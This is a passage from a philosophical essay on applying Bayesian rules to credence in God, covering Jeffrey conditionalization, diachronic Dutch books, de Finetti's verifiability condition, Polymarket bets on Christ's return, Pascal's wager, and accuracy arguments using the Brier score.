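Lewis's argument supposes that a person becomes certain of what she learns. Suppose instead that Hannah reads a confused newspaper report, which raises her credence in E from 0.5 to 0.7. Conditionalization does not tell her what to do, because she has not learned E. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for these cases, now known as Jeffrey conditionalization. His own example was looking at the colour of a cloth by candlelight. If experience changes a person's credence in E to q and affects her other opinions only through E, then

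new P(G) = P(G | E) × q + P(G | not-E) × (1 − q).

For Hannah, this gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If q is 1, the rule gives 0.8, the same as ordinary conditionalization.

Skyrms supports Jeffrey's rule with a betting argument about a jellybean of unknown colour and flavour. A bookmaker posts odds, posts them again after seeing the bean in dim light, and again after someone announces its true colour. The glimpse should not change the bookmaker's credence in each flavour *given* a colour. If it does, a bettor can exploit the difference once the colour is announced. Keeping these conditional credences fixed is the same as following Jeffrey's rule, and Skyrms also proved that a bookmaker who follows the rule cannot be exploited in this situation.

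Hannah's refusal to change her credence in G is stranger in this setting because it forces her to change other credences. If she keeps her credence in G at 0.5 after reading the newspaper, she cannot also keep her credence in G given E at 0.8, because her credence in G given not-E would then have to be −0.2. If she keeps her credence in G given not-E at 0.2, her credence in G given E has to fall to about 0.63, even though the report contained nothing about how God and the trial are connected.

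Jeffrey did not insist that conditional credences always stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this leaves open when it is reasonable to assume they do. A vivid religious experience might well change a person's view of what God would do, as well as her confidence that something happened, just as a surprising observation can change a scientist's view of what a theory predicts.

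People also become certain of things that are false. Suppose the newspaper misprints the result, and both Hannah and the bookmaker become certain that the trial found a benefit when it did not. He buys a bet on G from her for $0.50. When the mistake is discovered, the conditional bet lapses and she loses $0.15 on the side bet, but if God does not exist she keeps the $0.50 and finishes $0.35 ahead. So Lewis's original book does not guarantee a loss once such mistakes are possible.

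Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* describes a repair in which the bookmaker, after the result, buys back a *conditional* bet on G given E for $0.50, whatever the two of them have come to believe. If they are certain of E, Hannah thinks the price fair. If they are certain that E is false, she expects the bet to lapse and doesn't object. When E is true, she has bought at $0.80 and sold at $0.50, and the side bet reduces her loss to $0.15. When E is false, both conditional bets lapse and she loses $0.15 on the side bet. She therefore loses $0.15 whatever she and the bookmaker believe. Rescorla also shows that conditionalizers remain safe. The repair matters for theology, where people often disagree about whether an alleged miracle happened, but misread instruments create the same problem in a laboratory.

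### Which evidence might have come instead

In the prayer trial, Hannah knows that she will learn either E or not-E. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true. Pettigrew's examples of such situations include asking an expert a yes-or-no question and stepping on digital bathroom scales. Much of the evidence about God, such as a conversion experience, does not come from a list of possible results drawn up in advance.

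In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow argues that this assumption matters more than Bayesians have noticed, because without it conditionalizers can face a sure loss themselves. In his example, a psychologist has an object that is either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/3. You are about to enter a room where you will learn either that the object is green or that it is spherical, and nothing more. Learning that it is green rules out the blue sphere, and learning that it is spherical rules out the green cube. Either way, conditionalizing raises your credence that it is a green sphere to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy from you now, for $0.33, a bet that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere, then sell it back to you later for $0.50, so you lose $0.17 whichever you learn.

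Gallow then imagines two other people with the same credences. One will learn either "green" or "blue", and the other either "cubical" or "spherical". Each person's possible evidence forms a partition, so by the betting argument, the first should move to 1/2 on learning "green" and the second should move to 1/2 on learning "spherical". If the right response to evidence depends only on a person's earlier credences and on what she learns, you should do the same in both cases, which guarantees that you lose money. Gallow concludes that the betting argument does not support conditionalization as it is usually understood. Defenders of the argument must either restrict the rule to partitions or give up the premise that a rational person never faces a sure loss.

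A natural reply is that you learn "green" and also that you were told "green". If the psychologist would be equally likely to show you the colour or the shape of a green sphere, this extra fact brings your credence back to 1/3, and the sure loss disappears. Matthias Hild proposed updating in this way. Gallow answers that people do not always know exactly what they have learned. Someone who glimpses a distant, unmarked clock learns roughly where the hand is but cannot say exactly which positions the glimpse rules out.

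Hild's proposal is useful for a person who goes to hear a religious speaker and knows in advance that the speaker will present one of two facts, each of which favours theism. If she conditionalizes on the fact alone, her credence in God will rise whichever she hears, so she should also take into account that the speaker selected it. The same advice applies to a talk by an atheist who mentions only facts unfavourable to theism, and to a drug company that publishes only its successful trials. Gallow's own cases concern perception and natural experiments. The difficulty is widespread both in evidence about God and elsewhere, and whatever solves it for clocks and drug trials should solve it for religion.

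### Disagreeing with a future self

David Christensen objected in 1991 that the argument treats a person as if she had to agree with herself at different times. Suppose a husband has credence 0.8 in God and his wife has credence 0.5. A bookmaker can sell him a $1 bet on God for $0.80, buy one from her for $0.50, and make $0.30 whether or not God exists. This gives no reason to think either spouse is irrational. Why, then, should it be irrational for Hannah to have credence 0.8 at one time and 0.5 at another?

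There is certainly nothing wrong with merely changing one's mind. Gallow describes someone who buys a $1 bet on a proposition for $0.60, later receives evidence against it, and buys a $1 bet on its negation for $0.60. She will lose $0.20 either way, but she may have responded perfectly well to the evidence, and a bookmaker who knew no more than she did could not have planned it. Hannah's case differs because the conflict exists before the result arrives. Her credence in G given E is 0.8, but she already plans to have credence 0.5 in G if she learns E. The husband has no plan to adopt his wife's opinion. The comparison with the couple therefore counts against the idea that people must never disagree with their earlier selves, but it is a weaker reply to an objection to a plan that someone endorses now.

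The betting argument faces a difficulty because a person can expect to violate conditionalization without approving of doing so. Colin Howson complained in 1997 that the argument would condemn "the entirely rational claim that I may be induced to act irrationally", a line that Error Statistics' *U-Phil*, a blog post critical of Bayesian philosophy, quotes against Bayesians. If Hannah expects to ignore the trial because she knows that she is stubborn, her expectation may be accurate. The bookmaker can still profit from it, but the fault seems to lie in her future credence, not in her prediction of it.

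Van Fraassen made the problem sharper in 1984 by constructing a similar Dutch book for a much more doubtful principle. The Reflection principle requires that a person's credence in H, given that her future credence in H will be r, should itself be r:

P(H | my future credence in H is r) = r.

Suppose Hannah thinks that fear may raise her credence in God to 0.95 on her deathbed, without any new evidence. She sensibly sets her credence in God, given that this happens, at 0.5, whereas Reflection would require 0.95. A bookmaker can buy from her for $0.50 a bet on God that goes ahead only if her credence reaches 0.95, and sell it back to her for $0.95 if it does. With a side bet to cover the other possibility, she loses in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another counterexample, from William Talbott. You are almost certain that you ate spaghetti last night. In a year you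 will give this a probability of about 0.1 because you will have forgotten, but that is no reason to doubt it now.

Van Fraassen accepted both Reflection and conditionalization. Most philosophers reject Reflection, and some conclude that no diachronic Dutch book shows a failure of rationality. Others look for a relevant difference between the Dutch book arguments for the two principles. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani proposes that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. On this test, the Dutch books for the probability axioms succeed and the one for Reflection fails, but the status of conditionalization remains open. Rescorla rejects the test because people bet on particular claims, not on sentences that could mean anything.

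Rescorla answers that the book for Reflection requires the bookmaker to know Hannah's future credence infallibly. If her credence reaches 0.95 and he fails to notice, he will not come back to sell her the bet. If God does not exist, she will then keep the $0.50 and also win the side bet. He cannot rely on asking her, since people make mistakes about their own degrees of belief. The repaired book for conditionalization does not require this knowledge, and it works as long as Hannah and the bookmaker become certain of the same piece of evidence, even if it is false. Rescorla also proves that a person who obeys the axioms and conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss in these situations, whether or not she satisfies Reflection. This removes one reason for distrusting the betting argument for conditionalization, although Rescorla does not claim that the argument succeeds.

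So Hannah can distrust her deathbed self without being open to a Dutch book in Rescorla's sense. Her plan for the prayer trial is harder to defend, because she endorses it now while also thinking that a positive result would favour theism four to one. She may still have a practical reason for it. Skyrms grants that people should weigh the drawbacks of coherence against its benefits, and a steady religious life might be worth more to her than avoiding a loss that no real bookmaker will inflict. But someone could have the same kind of reason for refusing to update on a medical test, and it would not make 0.5 a better estimate of the probability that they are ill.

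## Bets about God: settlement and stakes

The strongest objection to using bets to study credences about God is that, unlike a bet on a horse race, a bet on theism may never be settled, because we may never find out whether God exists. Bruno de Finetti, one of the inventors of the Dutch book argument, accepted a version of this objection and assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify.

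### De Finetti's condition

Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, traces the restriction to de Finetti's view of what probabilities are for. De Finetti thought of them as instruments for managing uncertainty, and a probability for something a person will never find out doesn't help her do that. He explained coherence in the same practical way, as freedom from sure loss. If nobody can verify a proposition, the bettors never settle their bets on it and never lose, so there is no difference between coherent and incoherent credences in it. On this view Ruth, who was more confident of Christianity than of theism, was neither coherent nor incoherent.

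In later work de Finetti replaced the bookmaker with a penalty, partly because bettors who try to outwit each other may hide their real opinions. A person announces a number for an event and later incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between that number and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Berkovitz argues that the restriction carries over, because if nobody can discover whether the event happened, there is no penalty and no announcement is worse than any other.

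According to Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, de Finetti used the word "event" only for a question that neither bettor can yet answer, and only once both have agreed what would verify or disprove it. A theist and an atheist would find it hard to agree on such terms for G. In the paper's formal version, a sentence is inaccessible if the bettor can never reach a state of information that decides it, and its betting value is then 0.

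If G is inaccessible, then so is not-G, and a ticket on either is worth nothing. A ticket on "G or not-G" is still worth $1, because we can settle it by logic. These prices break the addition rule, but no bookmaker can profit from them, because the two separate tickets he could get for free would never pay out. The proof of the Dutch book theorem assumes that a ticket on a true proposition pays.

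De Finetti's condition probably does not put theism beyond the reach of probability, though. He called verifiability vague and never defined it, and Berkovitz thinks he allowed for verification that is highly theoretical or idealised. That may be enough to readmit theism. A strict version of the condition would also exclude many claims that have nothing to do with religion. Nobody will ever learn whether Julius Caesar slept badly the night before he crossed the Rubicon. A historian can still think it more likely than not, and she would be mistaken to be more confident that he slept badly and had a nightmare than that he slept badly. Some religious claims, meanwhile, easily meet the condition. "Jesus will return before 2027" is as verifiable as a claim about next year's election.

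The condition also depends on a philosophy that few Bayesians now share. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, remarks that de Finetti's focus on verifiable concepts has somewhat faded from philosophy. Ramsey and Skyrms treated the sure loss as a sign that a person values the same thing in two different ways, which she can do even with a ticket that nobody will ever cash. Berkovitz objects that this reading overlooks the role of verification in de Finetti's theory. He may be right about de Finetti, but a defender of the Dutch book argument does not have to follow de Finetti on this point.

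### Losing money without a verdict

The bookmaker can exploit Hannah, who plans to ignore the prayer trial, without learning whether God exists. If the trial finds a benefit, the ticket on G she bought and the one she sold cancel out. Her loss depends only on her prices and on the result of the trial, which anyone can read. The evidence E therefore meets de Finetti's condition even if G does not.

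Ruth can lose money without a verdict too. Her two trades left her $0.10 poorer, and she stays poorer even if nobody ever finds out whether Christianity or theism is true. Berkovitz's claim that unverifiable bets cause no loss holds only if the bettors postpone all payments until the verdict. If they pay for their tickets in advance, as at a racecourse, the loss comes before any verdict.

These replies assume that Ruth and Hannah price their tickets by their credences, and the lack of a verdict gives them a reason not to. A ticket on G pays only if G is true and someone establishes that it is. Suppose Hannah thinks that, if God exists, there is one chance in a hundred that anyone will ever prove it to a bookmaker's satisfaction. With credence 0.5 in G, she should value a $1 ticket at half a cent. If she thinks there is no chance at all, the ticket is worthless to her both before and after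 the trial, so a bookmaker can't profit by selling it to her and buying it back. She may still have credence 0.5 in G and plan to ignore the evidence, but nobody could tell either from her prices. The objection therefore succeeds against the premise that credences fix fair prices, at least for tickets that the bettor never expects to cash.

One could ask instead what Hannah would pay if an infallible judge were going to announce whether God exists. But such a judge would be somewhat godlike, so Hannah might think theism more probable supposing there is one. Her answer would then measure her credence given the judge, rather than her actual credence. She has to imagine a way of settling the question that is equally likely to be available whether or not God exists.

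### Refunding the bets that nobody settles

The same difficulty affects a more practical repair, in which the bookmaker refunds the price unless someone settles the question. This makes the ticket a conditional bet, like Hannah's bet on G given E. Let S be the proposition that someone settles whether God exists. The fair price of the ticket is then the credence in G given S:

P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / [P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | not-G) × P(not-G)].

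If a verdict is equally likely whether or not God exists, the right-hand side reduces to P(G), so the price again equals the credence, however small the chance of a verdict.

But God, if there is one, could settle the matter by appearing, and it is much harder to think of an event that would show everyone there is no God. Suppose only the truth of theism could ever be settled. Then P(S | not-G) is 0, the second term in the denominator disappears, and the fraction equals 1. This holds for every credence in G above 0, as long as the bet has some chance of being settled if God exists. An atheist with a credence of one in a million should value the ticket at a full dollar, just as a bishop should, because she either wins the dollar or gets her money back. Such a bet can only distinguish people who are certain there is no God from everyone else.

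In "Theology and Verification" (1960), the philosopher John Hick argued that theism would be verified after death. He was answering the charge that religious statements are empty because no experience could confirm them. He imagined two people travelling the same road, one believing that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. Nothing on the way decides between them, but when they turn the last corner, one will turn out to have been right all along. Hick did not think that survival alone would verify theism, since people might survive death in a universe without God. He had in mind an experience of God's purposes fulfilled.

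Hick accepted that the test could give a positive result but never a negative one, because if there is no life after death, nobody will be there to notice. He compared this with the claim that three sevens in a row occur in the decimal expansion of pi. Finding them would prove the claim, but no unsuccessful search, however long, could refute it.

If Hick is right, theism is verifiable, but a refundable bet on it that pays $1 has a fair price of $1. Even with a small chance of a verdict against theism, the fair price stays close to $1. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 that God exists, and thinks the chance of a verdict is 0.9 if God exists and 0.01 if not. Her fair price is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.007), or about $0.97.

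Betting prices can also misrepresent people's credences in claims that have nothing to do with God. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events, had traded about $12 million on whether the United States will confirm before 2027 that aliens exist. Someone who is almost sure that there is life elsewhere in the galaxy could sensibly price that contract near zero, because it pays on an official confirmation and not on the existence of aliens. Suppose the contract instead paid $1 if alien life exists, with a refund unless someone settled the question. Its fair price would be close to $1 even for a sceptic, because one discovery could confirm alien life but no practicable search could rule it out. Yet people have credences about aliens, and astronomers revise theirs when evidence arrives. The failure of a betting method for such claims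 is therefore no reason to think that the credences are exempt from the usual rules.

### When the stakes distort the price

Betting prices can be a poor guide to credences even when both parties know when a bet will be settled. An extra dollar matters less to a person as she gets richer, so a large bet could change how much she values the money. De Finetti assumed small payments because he thought this effect was negligible for small sums. But when the stakes are small, a bettor's other feelings about the bet matter more. Suppose a believer has credence 0.95 in God, and a bookmaker offers her a $1 ticket on "God does not exist" for one cent. By her credences the ticket is worth five cents. If she thinks that buying it would be disloyal to God, an expected profit of four cents will not change her mind. An observer who ignored her scruple would wrongly infer from her refusal that her credence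 in God was above 0.99. Raising the stakes might overcome the scruple, but a large bet could again change how much she values the money.

A second distortion arises when the truth of the proposition would change the value of money. Suppose a woman has credence 0.9 that Jesus will return this year, and thinks that a dollar would then be worth to her a hundredth of what it is worth now. A ticket that pays $1 if he returns is worth just under one cent to her (0.9 × 0.01). A ticket that pays $1 if he doesn't is worth $0.10, since the dollar would keep its value. Her two prices add up to about $0.11 rather than $1, and only the price of the ticket against his return is a good guide to her credence.

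Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) found a way around this problem in *The economics of faith*. Harold Camping, the head of the Californian broadcaster Family Radio, had announced that Jesus would return and take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, the economists offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, payable four weeks later, when the money would be useless to them if Camping was right. They offered the same choices to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Jesus to return but did not accept Camping's date.

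The great majority of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500. The Adventists were mostly willing to wait for modestly larger sums, as people usually are in studies of patience, so the followers were probably not just impatient or doubtful that the researchers would pay. Someone willing to wait who still prefers $5 now to $500 later must think there is less than a 1% chance that the later money will be of use to her. This suggests that most of the followers had credences above 0.99 in the prophecy. However, there were only a few dozen participants, and for the followers, taking the later payment meant betting against their teacher's prophecy in front of strangers. A follower with credence 0.8 might have given up a good deal of money to avoid that. Even so, the experiment shows that economists can study a theological hypothesis with the same methods they use for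 other beliefs, provided that it has consequences by a certain date.

### Contracts on the return of Jesus

On Polymarket, a contract costs between $0 and $1 and pays $1 if its answer, Yes or No, is correct. In spring 2025 the site opened a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Neyman (2025) reports in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* that traders wagered over $100,000 in the first three days, and that the price of Yes rose as high as 5 cents before steadying at 3. It was still 3 cents on 3 April, when Firstpost's *Jesus to return in 2025?* (2025) reported that a "consensus of credible sources" would determine the result and that it was unclear who would count as credible. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that traders had placed some $3.3 million by the end of the year, and the market paid out on No.

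The market for 2026 has been much bigger. Fortune reported that trading had reached $45 million by mid-March, and Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, puts the total at over $70 million by December, with Yes between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year.

Yes could trade at a few cents even if every trader thought the return of Jesus impossible, so the price doesn't show that traders give it a probability of a few per cent. A No contract pays $1 only at the end of the year, so the buyer's money is tied up until then. Parry compares it with a US Treasury bill, which pays about 4% a year with much less risk. To match that rate over a full year, a No contract that is certain to win has to cost 1/1.04 of a dollar, or about 96 cents. Since the Yes and No prices add up to about a dollar, Yes then costs about 4 cents. Neyman calculated that pushing the price of Yes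 down to 1 cent in 2025 would have required locking up over $1 million for the rest of the year, for a return of about 1%.

This explains why few people bet heavily on No, but not why anyone buys Yes. Neyman considers three explanations and doubts all of them. The buyers might be sincere believers, but he thinks fundamentalist Christians rarely trade on such sites. They might expect Polymarket to declare the wrong result, but a 3% chance of that seems too high. Or they might be joking, but several had spent hundreds of dollars. His preferred theory, from a friend who trades on the site, is that they are betting on other traders' need for cash. When an exciting market opens, people who hold No will want to sell it to free their money, which lowers the price of No and raises the price of Yes. Something similar happened in the 2024 US presidential election. A few days before the election, Yes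 contracts on Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky traded at about 0.3 cents, and on election day they rose to about 1.5 cents. Anyone who bought at the lower price and sold on election day made about five times their money, although Harris had almost no chance in Kentucky. Neyman suggests that a market called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025" could show the same pattern.

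Cash shortages are probably only part of the explanation. Commenters on Neyman's post pointed out that Polymarket pays rewards to people who post offers on both sides of a market, which gives them a reason to bid for Yes even if they think it will lose. In February 2026 the price of Yes rose from under 2 cents to about 4 cents. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* attributed the rise to a second market, on whether the price in the first would go above 5 cents. People who had bet on a rise could profit by buying Yes in the first market to push up its price.

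A Christian who was fairly confident of a return in 2026 would have had little reason to correct these prices. One commenter on Neyman's post observed that people would probably stop using money if Jesus came back, so the winners would never profit. The contract's price is therefore a poor guide to anyone's credence that Jesus will return. The problem is worst for events, religious or not, that nearly everyone considers very improbable, because a few cents of interest can then exceed the credence itself.

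### Pascal's wager

The best-known bet about God does not measure belief at all. Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, argued that a person who cannot settle by reason whether God exists should wager that God does. Oppy, in *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, sets out the standard modern version. Let p be a person's credence in God, and let B be the cost of believing, such as time spent in church and pleasures given up. The payoffs are:

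| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | infinite | −B |
| Do not believe | little or nothing | 0 |

If the probability that God exists is above 0, believing has infinite expected value and not believing has finite expected value. So anyone who wants to maximise expected value should try to believe.

In the betting arguments for probabilism, the payoff is a fixed sum and the price depends on the person's credence. In Pascal's wager, the person already has a credence, and the size of the reward is supposed to tell her what to do. Since the advice is the same for every credence above 0, we can infer almost nothing about how probable she thinks God is from her decision to accept it. Her decision also doesn't make God any more probable. A woman with credence 0.05 who accepts the wager has a reason to want to believe, but her credence is still 0.05.

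Pascal knew that people cannot simply choose to believe, so he advised them to go to mass and keep company with believers until belief came. Suppose the woman is sure that this will raise her credence to 0.9 without giving her any new evidence. Her plan violates conditionalization. A bookmaker who knows her plan can buy from her, for $0.05, a ticket that pays $1 if God exists, and sell it back to her later for $0.90, so she loses $0.85 whether or not God exists. Pascal would reply that a loss of $0.85 is small compared with an infinite reward. If the payoffs are right, he has a point about what is worth doing, but this doesn't change the probability that God exists.

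Augenblick and colleagues used the logic of the wager to model faith as a "demand for beliefs". On this model, a person who values believing, for whatever reason, will give up some money to do so, and the amount measures the strength of her demand. They therefore varied the sum they offered Camping's followers. If the followers had valued their faith only slightly, larger sums should have persuaded more of them to take the later payment.

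The wager also requires a probability that God exists, which some of its admirers would like to avoid giving. Oppy points out that if reason had nothing to contribute on the question, no probability would be better than any other, and there would be none to put in the decision table. A person who thinks probability does not apply to God therefore cannot rely on the wager. Oppy takes Pascal's claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists to mean only that theoretical arguments will not persuade atheists and agnostics.

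Infinite value causes a different problem, which Oppy credits to Anthony Duff. Anything a person does might eventually lead her to believe in God. If the probability of that is above 0, every action has infinite expected value, including not going to church, and the wager does not recommend one action over another.

Another objection to Pascal's wager is that there are other possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* discusses a stronger version, which adds a god who saves only people without religious belief. If that god has any probability above 0, not believing also has infinite expected value, and the wager no longer favours belief.

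Duncan does not think the wager fails so easily. He imagines two lotteries with the same prize. One ticket wins 999,999 times in a million, and the other wins once in a million. The first is plainly the better choice and should remain so however large the prize, but if the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same expected value. He therefore replaces infinity with a finite number, H, large enough to outweigh all earthly goods. Let c be the credence in a god who saves only Christians, and s the credence in a god who saves only non-believers. Leaving out worldly gains and losses, which are tiny compared with H, choosing Christianity is worth H × c and choosing non-belief is worth H × s. Christianity is the better choice only if c is greater than s. If c is 0.01, s is 0.001 and H is a million, Christianity is worth 9,000 units more. If c and s are equal, Christianity has no advantage, however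 large H is.

A Christian will say that c is far greater than s, because the New Testament offers testimony about Jesus and no scripture describes a god who prefers sceptics. Duncan replies that the Gospels contradict one another in places, and that their authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. He concludes that a responsible person should not rate c higher than s. Many historians and believers would dispute this. The disagreement is about how much the evidence should move a person's credences, and the size of the reward cannot settle it.

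## Accuracy arguments, which need no bets

People may have good reasons to price a ticket on God's existence at something other than their credence, so several philosophers have looked for an argument for the Bayesian rules that doesn't depend on prices. Accuracy arguments start from the idea that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth. Someone with credence 0.9 in theism is closer to the truth than someone with credence 0.4 if God exists, and further from it if God does not. The arguments are meant to show that anyone who breaks the rules is further from the truth than she needs to be.

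### The Brier score

Squared error measures how close a credence is to the truth. It is the square of the difference between the credence and 1 if the proposition is true, or between the credence and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 in theism has a squared error of 0.01 if God exists and 0.81 if not, while a credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way. A person's Brier score is the sum of the squared errors of her credences, so a lower score is better. The meteorologist George Brier proposed a version of it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts such as "the chance of rain is 30%".

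Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) explains why closeness should count by comparing guesses with estimates. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits in ten attempts is equally wrong whether he gets three or ten, but an estimate of two hits is much better if he gets three. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. Just as an estimate of 3.27 hits can be good although nobody can get 3.27 hits, a credence of 0.3 can be good although every truth value is 0 or 1.

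### Credences that are certain to be less accurate

Suppose a man has credence 0.6 in theism and 0.6 in its denial. If God exists, his inaccuracy score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If God does not exist, the two terms change places and the score is still 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, he would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The second pair of credences *accuracy-dominates* the first, which means it is more accurate whether or not God exists. The man can work this out without any evidence about God.

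We can see why by plotting credence in theism on one axis and credence in its denial on the other. The truth lies at (1, 0) if God exists and at (0, 1) if not, and the pairs that obey the axioms form the straight line between those points. The man's pair is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces his squared distance from each end of the line by the square of the distance he moves, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

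Ruth, with credence 0.4 in Christianity and 0.3 in theism, has the same problem. A credence of 0.35 in each would be more accurate in every case:

| What is true | Ruth's score | Score with 0.35 in each |
|---|---|---|
| Christianity, and so theism | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Theism, but not Christianity | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.245 |

De Finetti proved that for any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey the axioms and have a lower score in every possibility. Credences that obey the axioms do not have this weakness. If a person's credence in X is p, and her credence in not-X is 1 − p, she expects a credence of x in X to have a squared error of

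p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when x equals p, so she expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. No other credences can therefore be more accurate in every possibility, because she would then expect them to be more accurate than hers.

This result underlies de Finetti's penalty game, in which the penalties can be sums of money. Joyce objects that such games, like Dutch books, give a person a prudential reason to obey the axioms, whereas the theory of knowledge needs a reason connected with truth. He therefore drops the money and argues that a rational person should want accurate credences for the same reason that she should want true beliefs, and that it is irrational to keep credences that she can see are certain to be less accurate than others she could have.

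### What has to be true, and who has to know it

Joyce's argument assumes that "God exists" is either true or false, but not that anyone will ever find out which. De Finetti thought that a penalty nobody could collect did not count as a penalty, but a Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth, whether or not anyone can collect a penalty. The man with credence 0.6 in both "God exists" and its negation can know his score without knowing whether God exists, because it is 0.52 either way. The objection that nobody can settle bets on God therefore does not exempt theology from accuracy arguments.

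The argument depends on which possibilities count. Many theists think that God exists in every possible world if God exists at all. If only those worlds count, then anyone who is undecided about theism breaks the rule against dominated credences. If God exists in every possible world, a credence of 1 is more accurate than an intermediate credence in all of them, and if God exists in none, a credence of 0 is. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops a proposal of Ian Hacking's that avoids this result. On this proposal, the possibilities that count are those the person has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or other means. A logic student who has not finished checking a formula may reasonably be unsure of it, even if it is a logical truth. By the same standard, someone who has found no proof or disproof of God must count both possibilities, and an intermediate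 credence is appropriate.

This is more lenient than the usual axioms. If Ruth had never noticed that Christianity includes theism, she would have to count the possibility that Christianity is true and theism false, and no other credences would be more accurate than hers in all four cases. Once she notices, this defense no longer applies. The same leniency applies to the logic student, so it is not special to theology.

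### Expected accuracy and conditionalization

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, apply the idea to changes of credence. If Hannah keeps her credence in theism at 0.5 whatever the prayer trial finds, its squared error is certain to be 0.25. If she conditionalizes, she will move to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the result. By her own credences, there is a probability of 0.8 that the result will point the right way, leaving an error of 0.04, and a probability of 0.2 that it will mislead her, leaving an error of 0.64. Her expected squared error is

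0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

No other plan has as low an expected error. Since her credence in theism given a positive result is 0.8, moving to x after that result gives an expected error of (x − 0.8)² + 0.16, which is lowest when x is 0.8. Staying at 0.5 after either result adds 0.3² = 0.09 to her expected error. Greaves and Wallace prove in general that conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximises expected accuracy. Their proof does not require the trial, or anything else, to reveal whether God exists.

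The argument shows that Hannah should expect to do better by updating, not that she will. If God does not exist and the trial misleads her, she would have been closer to the truth at 0.5. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, point out that a plan can be worse in expectation without being inconsistent, and that some decision theorists allow people to avoid risk in ways that expected values do not reflect. They prove a stronger result about the sum of two inaccuracies, that of a person's present credences and that of the credences she plans to adopt. If the plan does not fit the present credences, some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total in every possibility.

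Three of Hannah's credences show how this works. She has credence 0.5 that the trial will find a benefit and credence 0.4 that it will find one and God exists, and she plans to have credence 0.5 in theism after a positive result. An alternative is to have credences of 0.55 and 0.32 and a plan to move to 0.58, which is about 0.32 / 0.55. After a negative result, only the first two numbers in each set count, because she never adopts the third.

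| What is true | Hannah's total | Alternative total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit found, God exists | 0.860 | 0.841 |
| Benefit found, God does not exist | 0.660 | 0.641 |
| No benefit found | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Like the betting argument, these arguments mainly concern plans and assume that Hannah knows in advance which results are possible. Pettigrew and Briggs add that showing she must carry out her plan when the result arrives requires a further, controversial premise.

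### Why squared error?

The choice of measure matters. If we add up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them, the man with two credences of 0.6 scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether or not God exists. Two credences of 0.5 also score 1, so this measure gives him no reason to change.

If inaccuracy is measured by the plain gap, a woman with credence 0.7 in theism expects a gap of 0.42 if she stays at 0.7, but only 0.3 if she becomes certain. She could therefore improve her expected accuracy by becoming certain of God without any new evidence. To avoid this, most defenders of accuracy arguments require a measure to be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone whose credences obey the axioms expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. The Brier score is the best-known example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments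 for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the dominance theorem holds for every continuous, strictly proper measure, so the argument does not depend on squaring.

It is less clear that a critic of the axioms has to accept strict propriety, which guarantees only that people whose credences obey the axioms will expect those credences to be more accurate than any others. Joyce argued in 2009 that any such credences could be the only rational response to some body of evidence, and that a good measure should not then encourage a person to abandon them. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argues that two assumptions about measuring accuracy in Joyce's original 1998 argument are implausible, and that the argument fails without them. Aaron Bronfman first raised another difficulty, which is that if many measures are acceptable, each may favour different replacements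 for the same faulty credences. Someone who does not know which measure to trust might then reasonably keep the credences she has. None of these objections depends on what the credences are about, so if they succeed, they weaken the case for the axioms in meteorology as well.

### Is accuracy the only thing that matters?

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have objected that people should also match their credences to their evidence, and that this aim can conflict with the aim of accuracy. Suppose Ruth's evidence supports theism to degree 0.3. Any pair of credences that is more accurate than hers in all three cases differs from hers in both numbers, so she could be certain of gaining accuracy only by giving up a credence that fits her evidence. In *Accuracy and Evidence* (2013), Pettigrew considers several ways of making the aim of matching the evidence precise, including one on which it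 limits the credences a person may choose from.

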